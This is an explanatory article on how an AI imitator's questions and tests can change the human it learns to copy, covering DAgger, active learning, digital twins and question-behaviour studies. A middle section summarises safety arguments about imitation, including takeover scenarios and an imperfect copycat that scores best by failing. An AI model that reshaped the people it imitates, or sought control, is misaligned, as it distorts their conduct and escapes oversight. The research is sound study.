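# Probing a human demonstrator: how questions and tests change the person an AI system is learning to imitate

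## What does it mean to probe a demonstrator, and what counts as changing the person?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system (the imitator) learns to act by copying a person (the demonstrator), so its designers don't have to write down a goal. The imitator can learn from whatever the demonstrator happens to do, but it can often learn faster by using probes. A probe is anything the imitator does to the demonstrator in order to learn, such as asking a question, setting a test, or showing some material and recording the reaction. Survey researchers, psychologists and people who run medical trials have known for decades that such probing can change what people answer, and sometimes what they do. This is a problem for imitation learning because the imitator's probes may change the person it is learning to copy.

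Suppose a software assistant is learning to answer a book editor's mail as she would, including authors' requests for more time, agents' manuscript submissions and reviewers' apologies for being late. The editor is the demonstrator and the assistant is the imitator. Products of roughly this kind exist. Fortune (2026) reported that Gmail's writing assistant analyses a user's past emails for style, greetings and sign-offs, and Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) promises drafts in the user's "natural voice". Researchers call the imitator a digital twin when it is a language model set up with one person's data to predict that person's responses.

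### Scoring an imitator

Developers measure how good an imitator is by keeping back some of the demonstrator's responses, called held-out responses, and comparing the imitator's predictions with them. For the editor, these could be replies she actually sent. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) describes a system that imitates eight people in the Enron archive, a large collection of one company's emails. The system drafts a reply without access to the real one, and once the real reply arrives, a program compares the two on twenty features of style.

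To score a predicted survey answer, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, divide its distance from the person's answer by the largest possible distance on the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Some researchers then divide accuracy by the person's own consistency. If the editor repeats her earlier answer to 80% of questions two weeks later, and the assistant matches 60% of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites twins that reach 86% on this measure on a large American social survey.

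A twin can score high while capturing little about the individual, because people resemble one another and a guess at the typical answer is often close. Kinzinger and Hartmann report an evaluation by Peng and colleagues in which twins with a full personal record reached an accuracy of 0.748, twins with only fourteen demographic facts reached 0.746, and a model with no personal information reached 0.734. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling a set of predictions among the respondents would leave the group's average and spread unchanged, though the predictions would then carry no information about who gave which answer. Researchers therefore also check whether a twin ranks people correctly against each other. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, concludes that low average error is not in itself evidence that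 a model has captured an individual.

### Why imitation looks safe

Part of the interest in imitators comes from AI safety. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. When the agent is a machine, he takes "what the user would do" to mean what the user would do if operating it by remote control, with outputs in exactly the same format as the machine's. A copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not try to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place, and the reason is easy to understand.

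Christiano nevertheless thinks the proposal is seriously flawed, because most realistic machines cannot copy a person exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as the person does, but takes ten seconds to stack them. If the robot always knocks them over, it matches the person 5% of the time; if it always stacks them, it never matches. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, also favours the robot that always fails. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the person's, it is ln(1/0.05), about 3.0, for that robot, and infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, since the person never does. So the copycat's promise holds for a perfect copy, but an imperfect copy does whatever scores best, which in this example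 is to fail every time.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a more modest claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, whereas training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections, most of which rest on the idea that some subroutine inside the imitator could seize control of its behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a different worry, that imitation need not hold a system to human level, because developers train such systems on almost everything people have written and then give them tools and fast search. This worry applies less to an assistant trained on one editor's mail, though that assistant could also work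 faster than she does and run in many copies.

The two safety arguments differ in how much they depend on the demonstrator staying the same. Cohen and Hutter's argument still holds if questioning changes the editor, because the editor is still a human with no intention of harming humanity. The copycat is supposed to do what "you" would do, which becomes ambiguous once the copying has changed you.

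### Watching and probing

An assistant that learns only from the editor's sent mail is learning by passive observation. This takes none of her time, but the archive covers only situations that have already come up. If no author has ever asked to withdraw a book a week before printing, the assistant has no example to copy. Active elicitation, in which the learner chooses probes and learns from the responses, can fill such gaps.

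A probe may be a question, a test situation or a stimulus. A question asks the editor to report something, such as how long she waits for an author to reply before she sends a reminder. A test situation requires her to act. For example, the assistant slips an invented request for an extension into her inbox and records her reply. A stimulus is material shown to her with no particular question, such as a hostile review of one of her books, to see how she reacts. The online post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes to gather data for a safe imitator largely with stimuli. A group of people would live in a house with a computer that shows them images, videos and audio files, and the imitator would learn to reproduce the keystrokes they type in response.

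A query is a probe that asks the demonstrator what to do, or to act, in a given situation. It can be a question, such as "What would you write back to this agent?", or a test situation, such as a live message forwarded for her to answer. "Do you think of yourself as patient?" is a probe but not a query. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator acts by itself where its best models of the demonstrator agree and becomes more likely to hand her the decision as they diverge. Other methods pick the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the predicted average reduction in the learner's uncertainty from asking it.

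Whether a learner intervenes is separate from whether the person knows she is being observed. *Does measuring people change them?* (French and Sutton, 2011) describes an experiment at a motorway service station in which researchers varied messages about hand-washing and counted uses of the soap dispensers with electronic sensors. The messages were an intervention, but the people washing their hands did not know they were in a study. The editor may be in the reverse position, since her assistant asks her nothing but she knows that it reads every word she sends.

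### Three meanings of measurement reactivity

Measurement reactivity is the general name for what probing does to people. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, use the term for changes that measurement produces in people's behaviour, emotions and "the data they provide about themselves". The definition in an earlier protocol from the same project, *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, included only changes in the people. The difference matters for an imitator because data about a person can change while the person does not.

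In the first, the answer is distorted and the person is unaffected. After sixty invented requests, the editor is bored and types "no" to the rest, while her real correspondence goes on as before. Answers can also change because someone starts to use the rating scale differently. m-Path's *From Paper to Practice*, a post by Egon Dejonckheere about studies that question people repeatedly by phone, gives the case of someone who used to rate a certain level of stress at 75 out of 100, then lives through something far worse, and now rates the same level at 65. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, call a change confined to the answers reactivity in reporting, and note that most studies cannot tell it from real change because they have only the answers. An outside measure helps to separate the two. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal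 Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, asked people for a week how active they had been while a sensor on the thigh recorded their movement. If the reports and the sensor readings diverge as the days pass, the reporting has changed. For the editor, her ordinary sent mail could serve as the outside measure.

In the second, the person actually behaves differently, but only for a while. Dejonckheere describes a participant who stops napping to avoid missing the next survey, then naps again once the novelty wears off. Toledo and colleagues cite a ten-day study in which women took about 796 more steps on the first day than on later days. Another example is an editor who answers everything within the hour during the assistant's first week, then returns to their usual pace.

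In the third, the change lasts. A participant in another of Dejonckheere's examples notices from the surveys that scrolling through social media tends to leave them stressed, and cuts down. *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) suggests that a question can start someone thinking about a habit they had never considered, and that the thinking may lead to action. Repeating the question may add to the effect. According to *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people who know which questions are coming may adjust their behaviour in advance, and heightened self-monitoring might change them even after the study ends. If the editor is asked every Friday how many authors she has kept waiting, she may start to keep fewer of them waiting, and continue to do so after the question stops.

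The borders are not always sharp. Some people become better at describing their feelings as a study goes on, so that "bad" turns into "anxious" or "angry" while the feelings stay as they were. Their self-knowledge has changed and their emotions have not. Or suppose that after many questions about "urgent" messages the editor counts more of them as urgent. If only her ratings move, the answers have shifted; if she also starts to reply in a different order, so has her conduct. For an imitator the practical test is whether the change reaches the behaviour it is supposed to copy. (Dejonckheere reserves "measurement reactivity" for genuine change that comes from insight. Here the term keeps its wider sense.)

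Several better-known effects fall under this heading:

- The question-behaviour effect is a change in how often people do something, caused by asking them about it.
- An order effect is a change in the answer to one question caused by another question asked before it.
- Priming is the influence of an earlier stimulus on a later response, without the person intending it.
- Respondent fatigue is a decline in the effort or quality of answers as the number or length of questions grows.
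- The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed or studied.

The labels overlap, and McCambridge and colleagues argue that "Hawthorne effect" has too many meanings to be useful on its own. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity* distinguishes a person's reaction to being measured from their reaction to the thought that someone will see the result, and notes that most studies cannot separate the two.

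### Two people to imitate

If probing can change the editor, her assistant could aim to imitate either the unprobed person, meaning the editor as she would have behaved without any probing, or the editor as she is after being probed.

Suppose the editor would grant 60 of every 100 requests for more time if left alone. The assistant asks her thirty questions about deadlines, she decides she has been too strict, and from then on she grants 80. If the held-out responses come from next month's mail, an assistant that predicts 80% has no error, and one that learned from the old archive and predicts 60% is off by twenty points. Measured against what she would have done without the questions, the 60% prediction has no error and the 80% prediction is off by twenty points.

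The same reasoning works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Let R be the distance between the unprobed editor's behaviour and the probed editor's, and let E be the imitator's distance from the probed editor. The imitator's distance from the unprobed editor is then between |E − R| and E + R. A score computed after probing estimates E but not R. Even if the score is perfect and E is zero, the imitator's distance from the unprobed editor is exactly R.

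Dividing the score by the person's own consistency does not remove the problem, because the person has already answered the first round of questions when they answer the second. If the held-out responses are also answers to questions, an assistant may score higher by learning distortions that never appear in the editor's mail. The Enron emails are a cleaner test because no imitator had questioned or tested the people who wrote them.

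The editor's old mail is only a guide to how she would behave now if no one had questioned her, because she might have softened about deadlines anyway, after a promotion or a bad year for her authors. Cohen and colleagues remark of a sales representative writing to clients that a real relationship "cannot be rebooted", and neither can a demonstrator.

The right target depends on what the imitator is for. A researcher who wants to know how editors treat late authors needs the unprobed person. The editor, handing over her inbox, may well prefer the policy she reached after thinking about it, provided the questions helped her find that policy rather than suggested it to her. Cohen and colleagues do not have to make this choice for their strongest guarantees, because they assume a fair demonstrator, one whose behaviour does not depend on when the imitator queried her before.

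## How does an imitator choose its questions, and how much do they help?

The simplest imitator learns from a record of situations and what the demonstrator did in each. Its designers train a program to predict the action from the situation, which researchers call behaviour cloning, or passive imitation. This is like any other prediction problem, except that the imitator's actions affect which situations come next. Suppose the editor's assistant misreads an author's message and promises a deadline the editor would never have offered. The author's next message will be about that deadline, and the editor's archive has no example of how she handles such a message. The assistant is then more likely to make a second mistake, which would take it further from anything she has done.

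### How small errors grow

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse an imitator can do than its demonstrator. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator reaches on her own, and the task lasts T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. The imitator's total penalty can then exceed hers by as much as T²ε.

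The square appears because one error can lead to others. The chance that the first error falls on any given step is at most ε, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. In a correspondence of 20 messages with an error rate of 1%, the assistant would make 0.2 mistakes on average if errors stayed isolated. If the first error spoils the rest, the average can reach 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2.1. For 40 messages the same sum gives 8.2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the mistakes.

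More demonstrations do not always help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track where a kart that leaves the road falls off. A human player supplied the correct steering. The passive learner, which learned only from the human's laps, did not improve with more of them, because they were nearly all alike and it could not learn from them how to recover from a mistake.

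Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the imitator trains on the record.
2. The imitator performs the task, and the program logs every situation it gets into, including those that its own mistakes created.
3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with what she would have done there.
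4. The imitator retrains on all the data gathered so far, and the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, the designers keep the version that did best in validation. In the racing game, each round added about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. The researchers also tried the method on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. That program always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the passive learner had no example of what to do when it was right up against one, and it often stayed stuck. Under DAgger the learner also got stuck in early rounds, but it then received the expert's answer for that position.

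The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations gathered over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. When mistakes are easy to repair, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. When they are hard to repair, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over passive imitation disappears. For example, the editor can repair a careless promise with one apology, but she may need months to sort out a contract sent to the wrong author.

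The quadratic growth is a worst case, and later theory has narrowed the conditions under which it matters. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses passive imitation trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises an imitator more the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's actual action. The number of demonstrations needed then does not depend on the length of the task, as long as the total reward for the task stays within a fixed range and the class of policies considered is not too complex. Queries can still help on some tasks, such as those where the right action depends on how far the task has progressed.

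### Asking about fewer situations

DAgger requires many answers. In the racing experiment, the human player had supplied about 15,000 steering labels by the fifteenth round. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, argue that so many queries are impractical with human experts, and try to learn as good a policy from as few queries as possible.

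Choosing the queries can greatly reduce how many are needed. Suppose, for example, that the editor grants any extension up to a certain number of days and refuses anything longer, and the assistant knows only that her limit is one of 64 possible values. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining values, each answer rules out half of them, so six questions identify the limit. An assistant that waits for authors to write depends on some of them happening to ask for extensions just above and just below the limit.

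In general, to reach an error rate of ε, a passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, while an active learner often needs only a number proportional to log(1/ε). These rates hold when the class of policies is reasonably simple and contains the demonstrator's true policy. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% then requires ten times as many labels for the passive learner but only 50% more for the active one. Judah and colleagues extend the saving to tasks with many steps. Their bounds imply that coming within ε of the demonstrator's total reward over T steps takes on the order of T³/ε labels for passive imitation and T·log(T³/ε) for active imitation.

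An imitator can't easily tell which situations are worth asking about. If it asks wherever it is most uncertain, it may ask about situations that never arise. The paper's example is learning to balance a bicycle. A learner may be very unsure what to do once the bicycle is in an unavoidable fall, but no action helps there, so the answer is useless and a human expert would find the question a waste of time.

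To deal with this, their practical algorithm trains five versions of the imitator on random resamples of the answers so far and runs them in a simulator. It scores situations by multiplying how often similar ones occur by how much the versions disagree about them, then looks for the highest-scoring situation and asks the expert about it. The conservative imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also asks where its models of the demonstrator diverge, though more for safety than to reduce the number of questions.

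On a standard test in which a cart must balance a pole, the algorithm matched the expert after 30 to 35 queries, while the passive learner needed about 100 to come close. A learner that queried the most uncertain situation, regardless of how often it occurred, did badly. Another queried only when its confidence fell below a threshold, but its confidence rose too early, so it stopped querying and ended up with a worse policy. In a battle game, passive learning improved quickly for ten queries and then stalled, while the active methods kept improving.

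The experts in the balancing and battle tests were programs, whose answers don't change with repeated questioning. Asking a person fewer questions should disturb them less, but the chosen queries in the pole-balancing test clustered near the boundary where the expert switches from one action to the other. For the editor, these would be the requests she finds hardest to decide, such as one for 31 days when her limit is around 30. If she has no settled view about such cases, the question may lead her to form one.

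### Expected information gain

Many methods choose questions by an explicit calculation. The imitator holds several models of the demonstrator and gives each a probability. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of those probabilities, H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m), in bits. The expected information gain of a question q is the current entropy minus the average entropy after hearing the answer:

EIG(q) = H(M) − Σₐ P(a | q) · H(M | q, a)

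The sum runs over the possible answers a, each weighted by how likely the imitator thinks it is.

Suppose there are only two models of the editor, one lenient with late authors and one strict, and they are equally likely. The starting entropy is 1 bit. The assistant could ask whether she would grant a second extension on the same book. The lenient editor would say yes with probability 0.9, and the strict one with probability 0.1. Either answer leaves the assistant 90% sure of one model and reduces the entropy to about 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

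The assistant could instead ask whether she likes to hear from authors before a deadline passes. The lenient editor would say "yes" with probability 0.6 and the strict one with probability 0.4. Either answer leaves the assistant only 60% sure which editor she is, with an entropy of about 0.97 bits, so the gain is about 0.03 bits. It would take at least nineteen questions of this kind to match one of the first kind, even if each answer were independent evidence.

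Picking the best question at each turn can still be short-sighted, because a question that tells the imitator little by itself may make later questions more useful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, plan several questions ahead. Their system repeatedly shows someone two options and asks which is better. It models the person as having a score U for every option and preferring a to b with probability e^U(a) / (e^U(a) + e^U(b)), so the choice is nearly random when the scores are close and becomes nearly certain as the gap between them grows. After each answer, the system updates its estimate of the scores. It then searches possible sequences of questions and answers for the one that should reduce its uncertainty most in total.

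These calculations assume, as Wang, Liu and colleagues state openly, that the person answers every comparison from one "intrinsic" set of preferences. The same assumption is built into the formula above, where M stands for the same person before and after the question. If a question changes her, the calculation will be wrong and the assistant will have no way to notice. Suppose a strict editor has a 30% chance of becoming lenient after answering, because the question made her reconsider. The assistant still calculates that 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, but the correct figure for the editor as she is now averages 0.66 bits. In a system like Wang, Liu and colleagues', later answers that conflict with earlier ones would look like noise around a fixed preference.

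### Rewarding the imitator for new behaviour

An imitator can also learn how to probe. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), the demonstrator is a simulated character that walks through the nearest gap in a wall to reach the other half of a room. If the room never changes, a passive learner sees one route and may learn only that route. A probing learner can remove a block from the wall, see the demonstrator take the new gap, and find out that the demonstrator was looking for the shortest way through.

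The learner trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action and, alongside it, a policy for probing the demonstrator. The model includes a list of numbers, m, that summarises the demonstrator's behaviour so far. The learner trains the probing policy by trial and error, with a reward at each step of ‖mₜ − mₜ₋₁‖², the squared distance between the summaries before and after the demonstrator's latest action. The reward is larger when the demonstrator's observed behaviour changes more, and it includes nothing for any outside goal. The researchers hold the summarising network fixed while the probing policy is training, so the learner can't earn reward by changing its own model.

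Shu and colleagues tried this on three tasks in small grid worlds and on a sorting task in which the learner could change one of the numbers while the demonstrator sorted them. For each task, they trained the learner in one setting and tested it in new ones. The learner trained to probe predicted the demonstrator's actions better than learners that observed passively or probed at random, and better than learners trained with two other curiosity-based reward schemes.

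This is good evidence that probing can improve a model of a demonstrator that does not react to being probed. The demonstrators were fixed programs, and Shu and colleagues assume that a demonstrator always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully. They also removed the learner from the environment before the test, so they scored predictions of unprobed behaviour. A fixed program follows the same rules after a learner has moved its walls, but a person might not. The reward depends only on how much the summary changes, so a probe that reveals something about the editor the assistant had not seen can receive as much reward as one that gives her a new habit.

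### Language models as interviewers

Most systems that now question people at length are language models, which choose their questions less formally. The model receives a written guide and the conversation so far, then produces the next question without having to calculate an information gain.

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, used such a system to interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy, some by voice and some by typed chat. They instructed the model to stay neutral, listen actively and follow up without steering people towards an answer. They chose open conversation partly because they were concerned about reactivity, meaning that a fixed list of options can give people ideas they did not have before. The choice of follow-ups depended on the underlying model. A newer model given the same instructions asked so many probing questions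 that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to the older one.

Developers can also train a language model to ask good questions. Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a written profile of someone's taste in films. They delete it piece by piece, beginning with the most specific details, and for each deleted piece a model writes a question that would recover it. They then train another model to ask those questions in reverse order, moving from broad ones, such as favourite genres, to narrow ones, such as favourite directors. In the evaluation, a third language model played the user and took its answers from the full profile. This shows that the questioner can recover an existing profile, but a person may not have a ready answer to every question and may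 make one up when asked.

### Does probing improve the copy?

The best evidence on real people comes from digital twins. Researchers usually build one by putting a person's answers or interview transcript into a language model's instructions and telling the model to answer new questions as that person would.

In the largest interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script about their lives and opinions and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then completed a large social survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money.

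On the social survey, twins given only demographic facts matched 60.4% of the person's answers, hardly better than always choosing the sample's most common answer (59.3%). Twins given the interview matched 69.4%, those given the person's other survey answers matched 69.3%, and those given both matched 72.8%. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. So on this survey, extensive questioning with both sources closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the demographic twins' accuracy and the participants' own consistency.

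The returns to questioning seem to fall quickly. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, which keeps about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. A 24-minute interview might not have worked as well as these cut transcripts, since every participant had sat through the full two hours, and a short interview might not produce the same kind of material. The interview did not help in the economic games, where the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 with it and 0.27 with demographics alone.

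*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller gains. Its twins drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, which took an average of 145 minutes over four sessions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. As described earlier, these twins were no more accurate on average than twins given only fourteen demographic facts, but they were somewhat better at ranking people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.20 with the full record and 0.15 with demographics alone.

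An imitator can get better at ranking people without predicting their individual answers more accurately. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with the same demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both. Twins built from fuller information might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each.

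The two studies differ in their measures, their models and how closely the test resembled the earlier questions. Park and colleagues' interview covered politics, family and work, as did the social survey they used as a test. They removed 27 survey items that nearly duplicated interview questions, but estimate that participants' interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining items and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on materials and situations that were largely new. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study were also unlike the interview, since people reveal little in a life story about how they will divide money with a stranger.

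Neither study compared adaptive questions with fixed ones, so they don't show whether the interviewer's choice of follow-ups matters. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by randomly assigning American homeowners to one of two interviews about replacing windows and doors. In one, completed by 139 people, a language model had a goal for each topic and chose what to ask next. In the other, completed by 154, participants recorded answers to fixed questions with no follow-up. Both groups then reacted to two mailed advertisements, two commercials and two sets of marketing claims, which the researchers held back from the digital twins.

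The adaptive interviews clearly drew more out of people. Participants spoke for 8.1 minutes rather than 4.3 and usually covered more themes. In describing how they had gone about a purchase, for example, they touched on 7.3 themes on average against 5.9. Yet the twins gained nothing from it:

| Test | Adaptive interview | Fixed interview |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ratings of advertisements (1 = perfect) | 0.743 | 0.742 |
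| Agreement on rankings of claims (1 = same order, −1 = reversed) | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Similarity of twins' explanations to people's own (1 = most similar) | 0.744 | 0.758 |

The fixed interviews did slightly better on the explanations. A large benefit from adaptive questioning looks unlikely in this setting, but with groups of about 150, the study could have missed a small one. It also covered only one kind of product and one interviewing system.

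Asking a person to respond to a case like the one in the test improved a twin's predictions more than a long interview about the subject did. When Deng and colleagues gave a twin the person's reaction to one commercial and asked it to predict the reaction to the other, and did the same with the mailed advertisements, accuracy on the ratings rose from 0.743 to 0.787. In the same group, the whole interview and four questionnaires about shopping habits and attitudes had together raised it only from 0.731 to 0.743.

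DAgger similarly asks the demonstrator about the situations in which the imitator will have to act. This suggests that the editor's assistant may learn more from a few queries about real or realistic messages than from an hour of discussion about her approach to publishing. Deng and colleagues also found that twins reasoned more analytically than the people they copied, who often reacted to an advertisement's look or sound. Longer conversations about past decisions may not be enough for a twin to predict such reactions.

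### Which person do the scores describe?

A high score on held-out responses shows that a twin matches the person who gave those responses. In all three studies, that person had already answered the researchers' questions.

| Study | Questioning used to build the twin | Held-out responses |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Two-hour interview; in some versions, survey answers too | Survey, questionnaire and games, after the interview |
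| Deng and colleagues | Adaptive or fixed interview | Reactions to advertisements and claims, later in the same sitting |
| Peng and colleagues | More than 500 questions over four sessions | New studies with the same people, later |

Deng and colleagues' twins were therefore built to imitate people who had just spent part of a half-hour session talking about windows, doors and a particular brand. If the conversation made them more interested in warranties, that interest could affect both the transcript and their reactions to the advertisements, and predicting it would count toward the twin's accuracy. Peng and colleagues' design is less vulnerable to such short-lived effects because the test came separately, but its participants had still answered the 500 questions. Wuttke and colleagues built no twins, but they also held the interview before the standard survey, so people answered the survey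 just after discussing the subject.

Park and colleagues scored their twins mainly against the answers people gave after the interview. They also scored the twins against answers from two weeks later, and the ranking of the different kinds of twin stayed the same. This counts against the interview's advantage coming only from a passing mood or train of thought. It can't rule out that the interview changed people in a lasting way, because the later answers came from the same people who had been interviewed.

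Their measure of personal consistency has the same limitation. The second session repeated everything except the interview, so participants gave both sets of answers after being interviewed. On 108 of 131 survey items, they were more consistent over these two weeks than national survey respondents had been over gaps of about two years. Park and colleagues attribute this to the shorter interval, which is probably most of the explanation. But two hours of talking about their lives could also have helped people settle on their opinions, and the study can't separate the two effects without a group that skipped the interview.

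Deng and colleagues' results contain a small hint that the type of interview affected what people said afterwards. They built some twins from demographic facts alone, without either interview, so any difference in these twins' scores between the two groups has to come from the people or their answers. The demographic twins' explanations were closer to people's own after the fixed interview (0.734) than after the adaptive one (0.723), a gap that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Perhaps follow-up questions led people to explain themselves in a more individual way, which made their explanations harder to match using demographics alone. Deng and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the random assignment may simply have left slightly different people in the two groups. The demographic twins' accuracy on the ratings showed no clear difference (0.726 and 0.731), so it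 gives no similar sign that the interviews changed how much people liked the advertisements.

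## Does asking about a behaviour change the behaviour?

The digital-twin studies had no comparison group of people who weren't questioned, so they can't show how much the questions changed anyone. Psychologists have been making that comparison since 1980. They ask a randomly chosen group whether they will do a certain thing, ask the others nothing or something unrelated, and count how many in each group do it. The difference between the groups is the question-behaviour effect. It was often large in the early experiments but has been small or absent in later, much bigger trials.

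### Predictions that came true

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported three experiments in which people predicted how they would respond to a request and later received it. In the best-known experiment, 49% predicted that they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 31% did agree when asked. Among people who had made no prediction, 4% agreed. Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing", because making the prediction brought people's behaviour closer to it.

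Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the same approach with an election. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential vote, they telephoned 60 Ohio State University students who were registered to vote. They asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote and what their main reason was. All 32 said they would vote. According to official records, 87% of them did, compared with 62% of the students who were not asked for a prediction.

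The table sets these results beside others collected by Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*.

| Behaviour | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting | Did it without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect money for charity | 49% | 31% | 4% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the telephone | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 29% | 33% | 67% |
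| Vote for president | 100% | 87% | 62% |
| Visit their health club in the next week | 61% | 14% | 7% |

In the singing experiment, an imitator that treated people's answers as correct would look very accurate if its designers tested it on what the same people did next, because it would predict 44% and the true figure was 42%. It would be off by 24 points for people who had not been asked to predict. In the charity experiment, it would be off by 18 points for the people who had been asked and by 45 points for the others.

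These experiments were small. Sherman's had between 36 and 91 participants, and the voting result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. When Greenwald and colleagues asked unregistered students whether they would register, registration rose by about ten percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The health club result in the table could also have been chance, though members who had made a prediction averaged about ten visits over the next six months and the others about five.

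### Larger trials

Two follow-up studies did not reproduce the voting result. Spangenberg and Greenwald describe an unpublished one with 1,139 voters in Seattle, in which turnout was 86% among those who made a prediction and 87% among the rest. Turnout was so high that a question had little room to raise it. Smith, Gerber and Orlich then repeated the procedure in a New England town before a presidential primary in 2000. Greenwald's callers had always asked for both a prediction and a reason, so the new team tested each separately and together. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, neither had a significant effect on turnout, alone or combined, whatever the person's voting history.

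*Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports the largest test, which covered 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania. Turnout was 42.9% among people who were not called and 43.4% in the group assigned to be asked by phone if they intended to vote. Callers reached only about a quarter of that group. If the question affected only the people who heard it, it raised their turnout by about 2 points, though the margin of error comfortably includes zero.

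Another group heard the same question and then three more, about when they planned to vote, where they would set out from and what they would be doing just before. This raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among those reached. The whole increase came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, whose turnout rose by 9.1 points. Nickerson and Rogers had not predicted this, but they noticed that these people more often answered "do not know" to the planning questions, so the call may have led them to make a plan they didn't already have.

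### The exercise study

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) introduces the effect with an experiment by Williams, Block and Fitzsimons. Half the students estimated how likely they were to exercise, and the other half how likely they were to use illegal drugs, so each half served as the comparison group for the other. Asking about exercise raised reported exercise from 14% to 26% two months later.

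Schneider, Tahk and Krosnick obtained the data and found that the original team had miscalculated its statistics (*Reconsidering the impact of behavior prediction questions on illegal drug use*, 2007). With the error corrected, a difference in exercise as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in five, so the original study is weak evidence that the question had any effect.

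The same experiment had alarmed survey researchers because students who answered the drug question also reported more drug use, an average of 2.8 occasions against 1.1 for the other students. But the share who reported any drug use was 27% in both groups. Much of the difference came from two students who each reported 50 occasions, and without them the 2.8 average falls to 1.7.

### How large is the effect on average?

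Reviewers combine many such studies in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. They usually report the result as a standardised difference, written d or g, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If d is 0.24, the average person in the questioned group scores higher than about 59% of the unquestioned group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

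To make each result easier to interpret, the last column below shows how many of the people asked about a behaviour would do it if half of those not asked did.

| Review | Studies combined | Average effect | Share who would do it if questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests, all kinds of behaviour | 0.24 | 61% |
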